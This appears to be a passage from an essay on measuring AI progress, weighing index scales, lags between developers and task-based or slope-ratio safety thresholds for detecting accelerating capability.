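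Analysts can also show the result on two or three scales. For a claim that progress is accelerating, a good set would be index points, doublings of task length, and a scale on which later points are worth less. The third is easy to leave out, because the familiar alternatives to index points mostly make recent progress look faster. It is better to name the scales in advance, because an analyst who has seen the results can choose scales that agree. Even then, three scales are a small sample of the possibilities, and readers may adopt the one they like. Bond and Lang dealt with part of this problem by comparing their relabellings with familiar distributions, and an index report could similarly state how much more or less a point would be worth 15 points further up the index.

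Lags and dates avoid the problem for questions about who is ahead or catching up. But small corrections can make them jump, and they require two developers or countries that have reached the same score. We can't use them to determine whether the whole field sped up or how fast the leader is moving.

A safety threshold can be based on tasks instead of index points. A company might commit to new safeguards once its model repairs a broken training run without help in nine attempts out of ten. Changing an index's scale wouldn't affect this condition, and outside evaluators could test it. However, a short list of tasks can miss the dangerous ability, and developers may train on the tasks once they know them. Converting scores into outcomes, as Bond and Lang did with years of schooling, applies more broadly, but a safety rule usually has to take effect before those outcomes are known.

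Named tasks also can't express "twice the pace of progress", which is what Anthropic's threshold is about. A company that wants to keep such a rule could define it as a slope ratio of 2 on one fixed edition of its index, with the baseline period written down. Everyone with the scores would then agree on whether the company had crossed the threshold, without having to believe that points are equal units. But the rule would be a convention, and it could trigger too early or too late for the danger it is meant to catch. A fixed edition would also be less informative as scores approached 100%.
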